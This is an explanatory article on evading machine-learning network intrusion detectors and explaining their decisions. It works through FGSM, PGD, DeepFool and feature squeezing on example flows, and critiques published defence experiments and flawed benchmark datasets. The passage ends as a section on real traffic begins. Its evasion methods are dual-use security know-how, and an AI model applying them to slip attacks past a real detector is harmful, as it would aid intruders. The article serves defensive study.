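# Explainable adversarial mitigation for intrusion detection systems

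## How learned intrusion detectors work, fail and are explained

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or a computer and raises an alert when activity looks malicious. A firewall, by contrast, permits or refuses connections according to fixed rules. James P. Anderson sketched the idea of an IDS in 1980 as a set of tools for administrators reading access logs, and Dorothy Denning published a general model in 1986. Many systems now contain a detector, a machine-learning model that labels traffic as benign or malicious.

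Attackers can shape their traffic so that the detector labels it benign. The detector gives no reasons for its labels, so network operators have trouble telling a sound decision from a manipulated one. Explainable adversarial mitigation methods try to catch or repair the errors that attackers provoke, and also show why the system made its decision. These methods come from adversarial machine learning and explainable AI. Researchers mostly tested the standard tools of both fields first on images and text, which differ from network traffic.

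### From packets to an alert

When a laptop contacts a server, the two machines exchange packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header and usually some content. A monitoring device groups packets into flows, where every packet in a flow has the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol in its header. The device then summarizes each flow as a row of numbers called features. These typically include the duration of the connection, the bytes sent each way, the smallest, mean and largest packet sizes, and counts of the control flags in the headers of TCP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols. Software puts the features on a common scale, often by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The detector computes a score from the rescaled row. If the score passes a threshold, the IDS labels the flow malicious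 and adds an alert to a queue for a human analyst to review.

Detectors rely on these summaries partly out of necessity. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) attribute the shift to encryption, which hides packet contents, as well as privacy rules and the volume of traffic on fast links. Routers can export flow records in the standard NetFlow and IPFIX formats, so nobody has to inspect packet contents.

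*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) starts from the observation that flow summary statistics discard the distribution of the underlying traffic. For example, five packets of 100, 550, 550, 550 and 1,000 bytes have the same count, minimum, mean and maximum as five packets of 100, 100, 550, 1,000 and 1,000 bytes. A detector that uses only those four numbers cannot distinguish the two connections, and no explanation of its output can recover the difference.

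Features also constrain one another. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists rules for this, including that the largest packet in a flow cannot be smaller than the mean packet and that a flow outside TCP cannot have TCP flags. Editing the row freely will eventually produce values that no real connection could have.

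Detectors can also miss attacks because they judge each flow alone, which El Mahdaouy and colleagues describe as the usual practice. An infected machine may call its controller every ten minutes for a week, a pattern known as beaconing. Each call is a small, unremarkable flow, and the regularity is visible only when the flows are examined together.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

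A traditional IDS compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns that specialists have written for known attacks, such as a byte sequence that a particular worm sends. When a signature matches, the analyst can read it to see what triggered the alert. But a signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet, and attackers can often evade one by slightly changing a known attack.

A supervised classifier learns from flows that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The model may be a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a set of boosted trees or a neural network. Classifiers can recognise attack variants that no rule covers, but they also learn any incidental differences between the two classes in the training data. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that two of the most popular public datasets,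 CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, contain labelling errors and an artificial separation in time between benign and malicious traffic. A classifier can therefore score well on these datasets by learning when the traffic was recorded.

Anomaly detectors do without attack examples. They model normal traffic and flag what departs from it, so in principle they can catch an attack that is entirely new. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses the row of features $x$ into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds a row $\hat{x}$ from them. Engineers train the pair on benign traffic to make the reconstruction error small:

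$$e(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The middle of the network is too narrow to hold every detail of a flow, so it can preserve only the regularities of benign traffic, and the network reconstructs flows without those regularities less accurately. The operator sets a threshold for the reconstruction error, such as the value that 99% of held-out benign flows stay below, and the IDS alerts on any flow above it.

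For example, suppose that two standardised features, packets and bytes, always rise and fall together in benign traffic, and that the autoencoder can store only one number, their common level. It reconstructs a flow at (2, 2) as (2, 2) with no error, although the flow is far larger than average. It reconstructs a flow at (2, 0), which has many packets but an ordinary number of bytes, as (1, 1) with an error of 2. An attacker who keeps the usual relation between the features therefore goes undetected, and a harmless backup job with unusual proportions triggers an alert. The error is also split equally between the two features, although an analyst might well think that only one of them is unusual.

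Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector of any design can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags one benign flow in a thousand. The analyst gets 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in eleven is real. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite this base-rate problem, which Axelsson raised in 2000, as a reason high per-flow accuracy is not enough in operation. It is also a reason to want explanations, since an analyst has to review and dismiss the false alerts.

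### How attackers make a detector err

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary and sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment. The earliest cases were in network security, where researchers in 2006 poisoned systems that automatically generated worm signatures. An evasion attack happens after deployment and does not change the detector. The attacker alters malicious traffic so that the detector labels it benign, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Explainable mitigation deals mainly with evasion.

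An attacker's knowledge of the detector matters a good deal, but keeping the detector secret protects it less than it might seem to. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, and real cases often fall somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A transfer attack may need none, because the attacker trains a substitute model, crafts adversarial examples against it and sends them to the real target. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, a pattern that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) treated as a central fact to explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

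Most white-box methods use the gradient of the loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, and its gradient gives, for each feature, the direction of change that makes the model more wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

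The attacker moves each feature up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to each feature that the experiment allows.

One step can overshoot or miss, since the loss of a neural network curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and corrects after each:

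$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, usually those of at most $\varepsilon$ per feature, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted region back to its edge. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It repeatedly approximates the model as linear around the current point and steps to the decision boundary of that approximation.

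Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. They also turned the attack into a method of training, which looks for parameters that do well against the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

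This method is called adversarial training. Against the strongest attacks tested, the networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a set of small colour photographs. Any guarantee from such training covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and limiting those changes by size suits images better than network traffic. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a larger $\varepsilon$ fools the model more often but makes the change to an image easier to see. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore stands in for "a person would not notice". People don't inspect flow features by eye, so what matters for traffic is whether the packets remain valid and still do their harm. A feature-space attack edits the detector's input numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes real packets. A high attack success rate (the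 share of adversarial examples that get the benign label, or whatever else the attacker wants) therefore means less for a feature-space attack.

Defences have a poor record in this field. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Tramèr and others broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the target defence. A defence that stops standard FGSM and PGD attacks has passed an easier test and may still fail against adaptive ones.

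### Explaining a single decision

The most common kind of explanation in intrusion detection is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one decision. Several methods produce these numbers, and the definition of "contribution" varies among them.

SHAP takes its meaning from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features and the proceeds are the detector's score. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the score one would expect on learning only the values of the features in a subset $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

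$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. For example, if a score is 1 when two features are both high and 0 otherwise, and an unrevealed feature counts as low, then for an input where both are high, revealing the first feature leaves the score at 0 and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

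Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP and showed that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they thought desirable. The one that matters most for checking a decision is the sum property:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(z)]$$

The base value $\phi_0$ is the detector's average score, and the values assigned to the $M$ features add up to the difference between that average and this flow's score. Computing these values exactly requires considering every subset of features, and a detector with 40 features has more than a trillion subsets. In practice, software approximates the values, for example by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted regression, or by using the structure of decision trees.

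Computing $v(S)$ requires a way to score a flow when some features, such as the number of bytes, are unknown. One can draw the missing byte count from other flows regardless of the known features, or use only byte counts that are consistent with those features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the two choices agree only when the features are independent, which bytes and packets are not. The first choice can also make the detector score flows that could never occur. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who reports attributions should report the assumptions too. They also warn that an attribution describes the model relative to some reference, and supports causal claims only under further assumptions that people seldom state.

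*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) introduced LIME, which imitates the detector with a simple linear model. LIME generates many variants of the input, records the detector's output for each, and fits the linear model to these outputs, giving close variants more weight than distant ones. The model's coefficients are the explanation. Because the variants are sampled at random, a second run may give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

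For neural networks there is also integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

These values sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. A black picture can serve as the baseline for images, but network flows have no equally natural choice. For example, a row of feature averages may describe a connection that is partly TCP and partly not.

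A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "with a fifth fewer outbound bytes there would have been no alert". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed its use for people who want to understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different one next time. An intruder who uses such an explanation to avoid an alert is carrying out an evasion attack. Wachter and colleagues included a section on adversarial perturbations because they are mathematically close to counterfactuals.

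All these methods explain a black box after the fact, and the explanation may not match what the detector computes. How well it matches is called faithfulness. The alternative is a detector that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a shallow decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of such a simple model is the model itself. However, a simple model may detect fewer attacks, and even a weighted sum is hard to read when it has eighty features.

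### One flow, attacked and explained

Consider a detector of the readable kind. It scores three standardised features, say outbound bytes ($a$), packets per second ($b$) and duration ($c$), as

$$s = 1.5a + 1.0b + 0.5c - 2$$

and alerts when $s$ is above 0. The average flow is (0, 0, 0) and scores −2, which is the base value. A malicious flow at (1.2, 0.8, 0.4) scores 0.8, so the IDS raises an alert. For a linear detector, if one treats the features as independent, the SHAP value of a feature is simply its weight times its distance from the average. That gives 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which carry the score from −2 up to 0.8. The analyst can see that outbound bytes did most of the work.

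Now the attacker gets a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$. All three weights are positive, so FGSM lowers every feature by 0.3.

| Flow | Features (a, b, c) | SHAP values | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 1.8, 0.8, 0.2 | −2 + 2.8 = 0.8 | yes |
| Altered | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.35, 0.5, 0.05 | −2 + 1.9 = −0.1 | no |

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM is exact on a linear model, meaning that no other change within the budget lowers the score further. Here, any budget above about 0.27 is enough to cross the boundary. They explain the success of such attacks by the way small changes add up across features. The score moves by the budget times the average weight times the number of features, which is 0.3 × 1 × 3 = 0.9. If the detector had 60 features with the same average weight, a budget of 0.015 would have the same effect. DeepFool would lower the features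 by about 0.34, 0.23 and 0.11 to reach the boundary, with the largest change where the weight is largest. These calculations don't establish whether an attacker can send packets that yield any of these rows.

Both sets of SHAP values are perfectly faithful, but nothing in the second set shows that the flow was altered. Outbound bytes still rank first and duration last, and the values look like those of a milder flow of the same type, which is what the altered row describes. Someone with both rows could see that the contributions fell by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, but the defender has only the second row.

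The SHAP values in this example also depend on the reference. If the analyst compares the original flow with the typical traffic of a busy file server, at (1, 0, 0), instead of the network-wide average, the base value becomes −0.5 and the SHAP values become 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. Packets per second now contributes most, and outbound bytes drops to second place. The detector, the flow and the score are the same, and in both explanations the base value and SHAP values add up to the score. A record that keeps the SHAP values but not the reference is therefore hard to check.

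### Resistance and checkability

Operators want a learned detector to withstand crafted inputs and to make auditable decisions. A decision is auditable if the system records its inputs, model version, reasons and consequences well enough for someone else to check it. What the law means by accountability is a separate question. Progress on one goal can sometimes help with the other, because a person who understands a detector may be able to spot its mistakes.

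The three-feature detector is still a counterexample, because it is about as checkable as a detector can be and a small change to its input evades it. If anything, its openness helped the attacker, who can divide the SHAP value of 1.8 by the feature value of 1.2 to get the weight, 1.5. Resistance to attack does not make a detector explainable either. Adversarial training aims for a low loss under every permitted change, and a network can achieve that without anyone knowing which features drive its output. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks needed substantially more capacity than ordinary ones, which will not make them easier to interpret.

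An IDS that explains only its alerts produces no explanation when an evasion attack succeeds, because a successful evasion raises no alert. Unless the system also records the flows it let through, an auditor will find no explanation for the decision the attacker changed.

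## Experiments that alter features in benchmark datasets

The most common experiment on evasion requires only a public dataset of labelled network flows. Researchers split the rows at random into a training set and a test set, train a detector on the first, and measure its accuracy on the second. They then run FGSM, PGD or a similar attack on the test rows within a budget ε and measure the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is their estimate of the detector's fragility. The procedure requires few resources, other people can repeat it, and researchers can test any number of detectors against the same attack.

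These experiments are useful for comparing models. If two detectors use the same features and face equally strong attacks, and one loses 5 points of accuracy while the other loses 50, the second is more sensitive to that kind of change. The experiments can't measure how likely an intruder is to get past a working IDS, because that depends on what the intruder knows and can alter, the network's traffic, and whether real packets could produce the altered rows. Even comparisons between models can mislead, because the results depend heavily on which features the detector uses and how the experimenters scale ε.

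### A random forest that collapses

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran this experiment on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1,231,411 flows from the Army Cyber Institute. They used 30 features and 12 classes (benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack), and kept 246,283 flows for testing. They trained a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network built for sequences, though here each flow was a sequence of length one) and a model they call a convolutional neural network (CNN). By their own description the CNN is a stack of six fully connected layers, so the name is generous. These are the accuracies they report:

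| Attack | ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest has the best score on clean data but loses 73 points at the smallest budget, which Raj and colleagues call the "False Champion Problem". They recommend CNNs for production systems, but the CNN's advantage is large only at small budgets, and all three models perform about equally badly under the strongest attack.

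Their explanation is that each node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so a small increase in a value just below the threshold can send the sample down the other branch, possibly to a different label. A neural network computes a continuous function of its inputs, and a small change usually moves the score only slightly.

The way thresholds work doesn't alone explain the size of the collapse. The forest takes a vote of at least 100 trees with different thresholds. The vote can change on nearly every malicious flow only if something about the features places most of those flows within a hundredth of a standard deviation of thresholds that decide the outcome in most of the trees.

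The attacks on the three models weren't the same either. Raj and colleagues attacked the two neural networks with full knowledge of their gradients. A forest has no gradients, so they tested it on examples crafted against the CNN. Transferred examples are usually weaker than white-box ones, so this difference should have favoured the forest and can't explain its collapse. But the changes were chosen to mislead the CNN, and random changes of the same size might have lowered the forest's accuracy just as much. Raj and colleagues describe a test with random noise but report no accuracies for it.

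The feature list is a more likely cause. It includes a flow identifier, converted to an integer, and the time of the flow in seconds since 1970. *ACI-IoT-2023*, the paper that introduced the dataset, describes five days of recording in an emulated smart home. If the flows were evenly spaced over five full days, the standard deviation of the timestamp would be about 35 hours, and a budget of 0.01 would allow a shift of about 21 minutes. A forest that had learned when each attack took place could well label the shifted flow benign.

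The reported scores fit this account. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that labelled everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9%. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), averaged across classes and weighted by class size, would be 11.4%. The forest's figures at ε = 0.01 are 26.8% and 11.6%. Raj and colleagues don't mention this match, and their statement that benign classification "essentially failed completely" fits the account less well. Counting which labels the forest gave to which flows would settle the matter, as would retraining it without the identifier and the timestamp.

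Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, provide indirect support from another dataset, which contains 3.6 million flows and has each kind of attack in a separate period. They split the data by whole recording session and trained each model with and without timestamps. Timestamps raised a random forest's F1 score, averaged equally over benign and malicious traffic, from 92.6% to 97.4%, and that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, from 92.6% to 99.3%. A linear model gained nothing, and a neural network fell to 84.1%. Trees can isolate a time interval with two thresholds, one for the start and one for the end, so they can easily learn the recording schedule. In operation, every new flow is later than all the training data, so a detector that depends on the schedule would be unreliable even without an adversarial attack.

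Scaling also matters for the other features. Raj and colleagues describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the normalised feature range, but they divided each feature by its standard deviation, so it is 1% of a standard deviation. Because traffic features have long tails, that can be large compared with a typical value. If most flows last a tenth of a second but a few last for minutes, the standard deviation might be 20 seconds. The smallest budget would then allow a change of 0.2 seconds, enough to triple the duration of an ordinary flow or make it negative.

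A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that attacks evaded detection. Raj and colleagues altered benign test flows as well as malicious ones, and they counted a port scan mislabelled as a flood as an error, although the IDS would still raise an alert. They also report that reconnaissance attacks are intrinsically easier to disguise than password guessing, based on a measure they call CLEVER. The original CLEVER score estimates the smallest change that would fool a given model. Their formula is the average distance between flows of the same class and doesn't involve the detector.

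### Fifteen detectors and the same eight attacks

If thresholds were the problem, other tree-based models should also be fragile. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) partly tests this. The experiment used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several older datasets. Alatawi used eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, to craft adversarial examples against one feed-forward neural network, the surrogate, then tested them on that network and 14 other models. Alatawi altered only malicious flows and counted an attack as successful only when the detector labelled the altered flow normal, which is much closer to what an attacker wants.

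The tables report recall for ordinary and altered attacks together, but one can estimate the attack success rates from the numbers of flows. The rates are about 0.82 for the surrogate, the neural network that the attacks targeted, 0.71 for the random forest, 0.32 for a second neural network and 0.25 for LightGBM. The random forest is vulnerable here too, but LightGBM, which also consists of threshold splits, is the most resistant of the fifteen models. Using trees evidently doesn't in itself make a model vulnerable, and Raj and colleagues' advice to prefer neural networks doesn't hold for this dataset.

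Alatawi then tried three defences: ensembles of ordinary models, adversarially trained single models, and an adversarially trained ensemble. The adversarially trained ensemble cut the average attack success rate to 0.03. The abstract gives the rate for undefended models as 0.41, but the body of the paper gives 0.56, which is consistent with the recall figures.

The more serious problem with the 0.03 is that the same attacks were used in training and testing. All eight methods, run against the same surrogate with the same settings, produced 820,903 altered flows for training and 205,224 for testing, so the ensemble had to recognise more output from tools it had already seen. Alatawi trained it to classify traffic as normal, attack or adversarial, and added a second model that identified the tool behind each adversarial flow with 97% accuracy. The tools therefore leave recognisable patterns,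 which an ensemble can learn without becoming any harder to fool.

Some traces of adversarial attacks may exist only in feature space. For example, an attack that edits feature values without constraints can produce a flow with 7.3 packets. A detector that learns to flag fractional packet counts will do well in the test, but this will not help it against a real intruder, who can only send whole packets.

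The ensemble stopped every altered flow from seven of the attack methods used in its training, but ZOO, another of those methods, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, still succeeded 27% of the time. Alatawi reasonably limits the claim to this transfer setting and this set of attacks. Leaving each attack out of training in turn would have shown how much of the gain carries over to an unfamiliar method. The experiment also did not test an adaptive attacker who crafts examples against the finished ensemble.

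### What adversarial training costs

The min-max training of Mądry and colleagues must search again for the worst permitted change to each flow every time the model's parameters change. If that search uses 40 steps of PGD, the number Raj and colleagues used in their attacks, each update requires about 41 gradient calculations instead of one.

Alatawi's version is cheaper and weaker:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y})\big], \qquad \tilde{x} = A(\theta_s, x)$$

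Here $A$ is one of the eight attacks, $\theta_s$ denotes the surrogate's parameters, and $\tilde{y}$ is the label "adversarial". The altered flows $\tilde{x}$ depend on the surrogate and not on $\theta$, so they stay the same as the detector changes, and no inner maximisation remains. The detector is therefore trained on a fixed set of past attacks, whereas the min-max version trains it on attacks that adapt to it.

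The full version raises more false alerts and takes more computing time. The three-feature detector from the previous section illustrates why false alerts increase. There, a budget of 0.3 lets an attacker lower any score by 0.9. To catch every malicious flow that scored above 0 before alteration, the operator could move the alert threshold from 0 to −0.9, but every benign flow with a score between −0.9 and 0 would then raise an alert. Training can reduce these false alerts by changing the weights if the data contain another way to tell the two classes apart.

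Tafreshian and Zhang (2024), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found that adversarial training slightly increased false positives. They added defences in stages to an ensemble of conventional classifiers. On UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015, the ensemble's accuracy on altered traffic rose from 25% to 68% with adversarial training and class balancing, then to 79% with better features and 94% after tuning. Because adversarial training and class balancing were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown. Accuracy on unaltered traffic also rose, from 75% to 94%. The baseline was therefore a weak detector, and part of the gain on altered traffic may reflect better detection in general rather than resistance to attacks.

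*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested an adversarially trained ensemble on UNSW-NB15 and the older NSL-KDD. The ensemble detected 88% to 91% of the attacks produced by a generative network, but a nearest-neighbour classifier trained without adversarial examples had the best F1 score in every condition. That classifier labels a flow by the most similar flows in its training data. Its higher scores suggest some caution about the whole approach.

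### Ensembles and feature squeezing

The argument for an ensemble is that an attacker must fool most of its detectors at once. Suppose nine detectors vote, and an altered flow fools each with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the flow fools the majority about 10% of the time. If all nine make the same errors, it fools the majority 30% of the time. If the flow fools each detector with probability 0.56, it fools the majority about 64% of the time even when the errors are independent, so voting is worse than using a single detector.

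Alatawi's results look like the unfavourable cases. The ensembles combined nine of the models that performed best on clean data. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.60 against a simple majority vote, 0.55 against averaged probabilities and 0.52 when a further model combined the outputs, compared with an average of 0.56 against single models. Against PGD, plain ensembles failed 98% of the time. They did better than adversarial training against one variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes (success rates of 0.09 and 0.39 respectively), so the choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defences. Most of the final ensemble's benefit seems to come from its component models. On Alatawi's robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, a single adversarially trained LightGBM already scored 0.95, and the ensemble built from it scored 0.98. Using an ensemble also means running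 several models on every flow, and an analyst who wants reasons has to explain their combined output.

Feature squeezing leaves the detector unchanged. The defender rounds the inputs coarsely, runs the detector on both the original and the rounded row, and treats the row as suspicious if the outputs differ. The idea comes from image recognition, where pixels can lose much of their precision without changing what the picture shows.

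In the three-feature example, the malicious flow at (1.2, 0.8, 0.4) scores 0.8. An attacker who lowers each feature by 0.28 gets (0.92, 0.52, 0.12), which scores −0.04 and raises no alert. Rounded to whole numbers, this row becomes (1, 1, 0) and scores 0.5, and the disagreement between the two scores reveals the attack. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can lower each feature by 0.31 to get (0.89, 0.49, 0.09), which rounds to (1, 0, 0), and both versions score below zero. Rounding also causes a false alarm for a harmless flow at (0.6, 0.6, 0.1), which scores −0.45 but rounds to (1, 1, 0). Finer rounding would cause fewer false alarms but catch fewer attacks. Squeezing also does little for features such as protocol flags, which have no precision to lose. Alatawi's three defences don't include squeezing, and Raj and colleagues tested no defences, so neither study shows how it would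 perform on flow data.

### A smaller network instead of a defence

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, object to adversarial training because it is expensive and tends to protect only against the attack used in training. They asked whether a well-chosen network needs it in the first place. They tested about 2,200 configurations on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, varying the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features from 12 to 123, and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Before training they removed flow identifiers and timestamps, the two features that cast doubt on Raj and colleagues' result.

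Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks and, mostly, against networks with more features. The effect of features is expected with FGSM, since small changes add up over the inputs. Some of the additional features also encode categories, such as the region of an address, where only 0 and 1 make sense, so part of the added weakness may come from changes that nobody could make. With only 12 features, the network was easier to fool at some perturbation budgets than with 30, and the one-layer network's F1 score on clean traffic fell from 0.995 to 0.960. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made little difference.

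The recommended model has one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. At ε = 0.5, a very large budget, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than half the time against adversarially trained ReLU networks with four or five layers and all the features, and almost always against deep networks with other activation functions. The small network trained in 8 seconds, while the largest took 37 even without adversarial training.

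This result is useful for network design but is a poor test of adversarial training, because the adversarially trained networks were all deep and used every feature, and both choices had already proved harmful in the experiment. The experiment did not compare the recommended network with and without adversarial training. The recommended design and adversarial training could easily work best together.

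elShehaby and Matrawy's explanation for the success of ReLU is also less reassuring than they suggest. They credit gradient masking: a unit that outputs zero has a zero derivative, so the attack gets less information about which way to move. Masking hides adversarial examples from a method that follows gradients, and leaves them where they were. An attacker could train a similar network with a smoother activation function, craft examples against that, and transfer them. Alatawi's experiment found such transfers effective against many kinds of model, but elShehaby and Matrawy didn't try them on theirs.

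They also measured how far an attack lowered the probability that a network gave to the correct class. The typical drop was small for the deepest networks, which means that most of the altered flows had little effect on them. This doesn't support their conclusion that deep networks make their mistakes confidently, because a network that still gives the correct class a high probability hasn't made a mistake. The figures don't show how confident the networks were on the flows that did fool them.

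### Flaws in the datasets

All these comparisons assume that the detectors learned something about attacks. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined the raw packets behind seven popular datasets and more than 65 attack classes, and found questionable design in every dataset. Some attack traffic was mislabelled, and some attacks never took place because they were sent to closed ports. Much of the rest was highly repetitive. In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the same web page, so 97% of the flows had nearly the same number of bytes in reply. A random split puts near-copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets, so a detector can reach high test accuracy mostly by memorizing. Roy and Minu measured this effect on their own dataset, where a random split raised recall for some attacks by as much as 14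 points compared with keeping recording sessions apart.

A single feature is often enough to identify an attack in a benchmark dataset. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Flood and colleagues could identify a flooding tool called Hulk almost perfectly from the initial TCP window size, a setting for how much data a machine will accept at once. In CIC-IDS-2017, a classifier that used only this feature identified none of Hulk's flows, so the feature does not reflect a property of the attack itself.

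Such shortcuts distort measurements of evasion. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value, a counter in the packet header, separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy. The counter's starting value varies with the operating system, and the attacked machines happened to run different systems from the rest. Flood and colleagues wrote a trivial attack that gave malicious rows the protocol and time-to-live values of benign ones. It used no gradients and fooled every model they tried. AJSMA, a sophisticated published attack, also reached 100% success against the network it targeted, but averaged 79% when transferred to other networks and 17% against decision trees. The dataset can't rank attacks by quality if a two-line edit gets a perfect score. It is also a poor basis for ranking defences, since a defence may look strong only because the attack didn't change the features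 that serve as the decisive shortcut.

Flood and colleagues suggest another explanation for a collapse like that of Raj and colleagues' forest. They trained a random forest on web attacks from an older dataset, ISCX 2012, and changed the forest's two most important features, the bytes sent in each direction, without guidance from the model. The near-perfect F1 score fell quickly. They took this as a sign that the forest had learned a shortcut, and they recommend the test for detecting shortcuts. On this reading, a large loss of accuracy under a tiny change is a reason to inspect the features before drawing conclusions about the architecture.

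Corrected data can reduce some of these problems. Flood and colleagues repeated an experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with CADE, a system that flags unfamiliar kinds of traffic. With the original labels, removing the timestamp reduced CADE's F1 score on one attack from 0.9999 to 0.05. With corrected labels, the score was about 0.99 with or without the timestamp. Liu, Engelen and colleagues studied the errors in this dataset and its predecessor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), and elShehaby and Matrawy used the resulting improved version.

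Relabelling old recordings or converting them to a common format can't add variety that they never had. Alatawi's merged dataset has classes such as worms, ransomware and theft, which match those of UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT, three of the datasets that Flood and colleagues criticised. Flood and colleagues generated new traffic instead. They ran a denial-of-service attack under 60 combinations of bandwidth and page size, compared with one in CIC-IDS-2017, and used different runs for training and testing. The two sets overlapped far less than in the usual random split, so a detector could no longer pass the test by recognising flows nearly identical to those it was trained on.

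## Experiments with real traffic, and evidence about real attackers

An IDS computes its detector's input features from packets, so an intruder can't edit those features directly. To evade detection, the intruder has to send packets whose features look benign, and one change to the packets usually alters several features at once.

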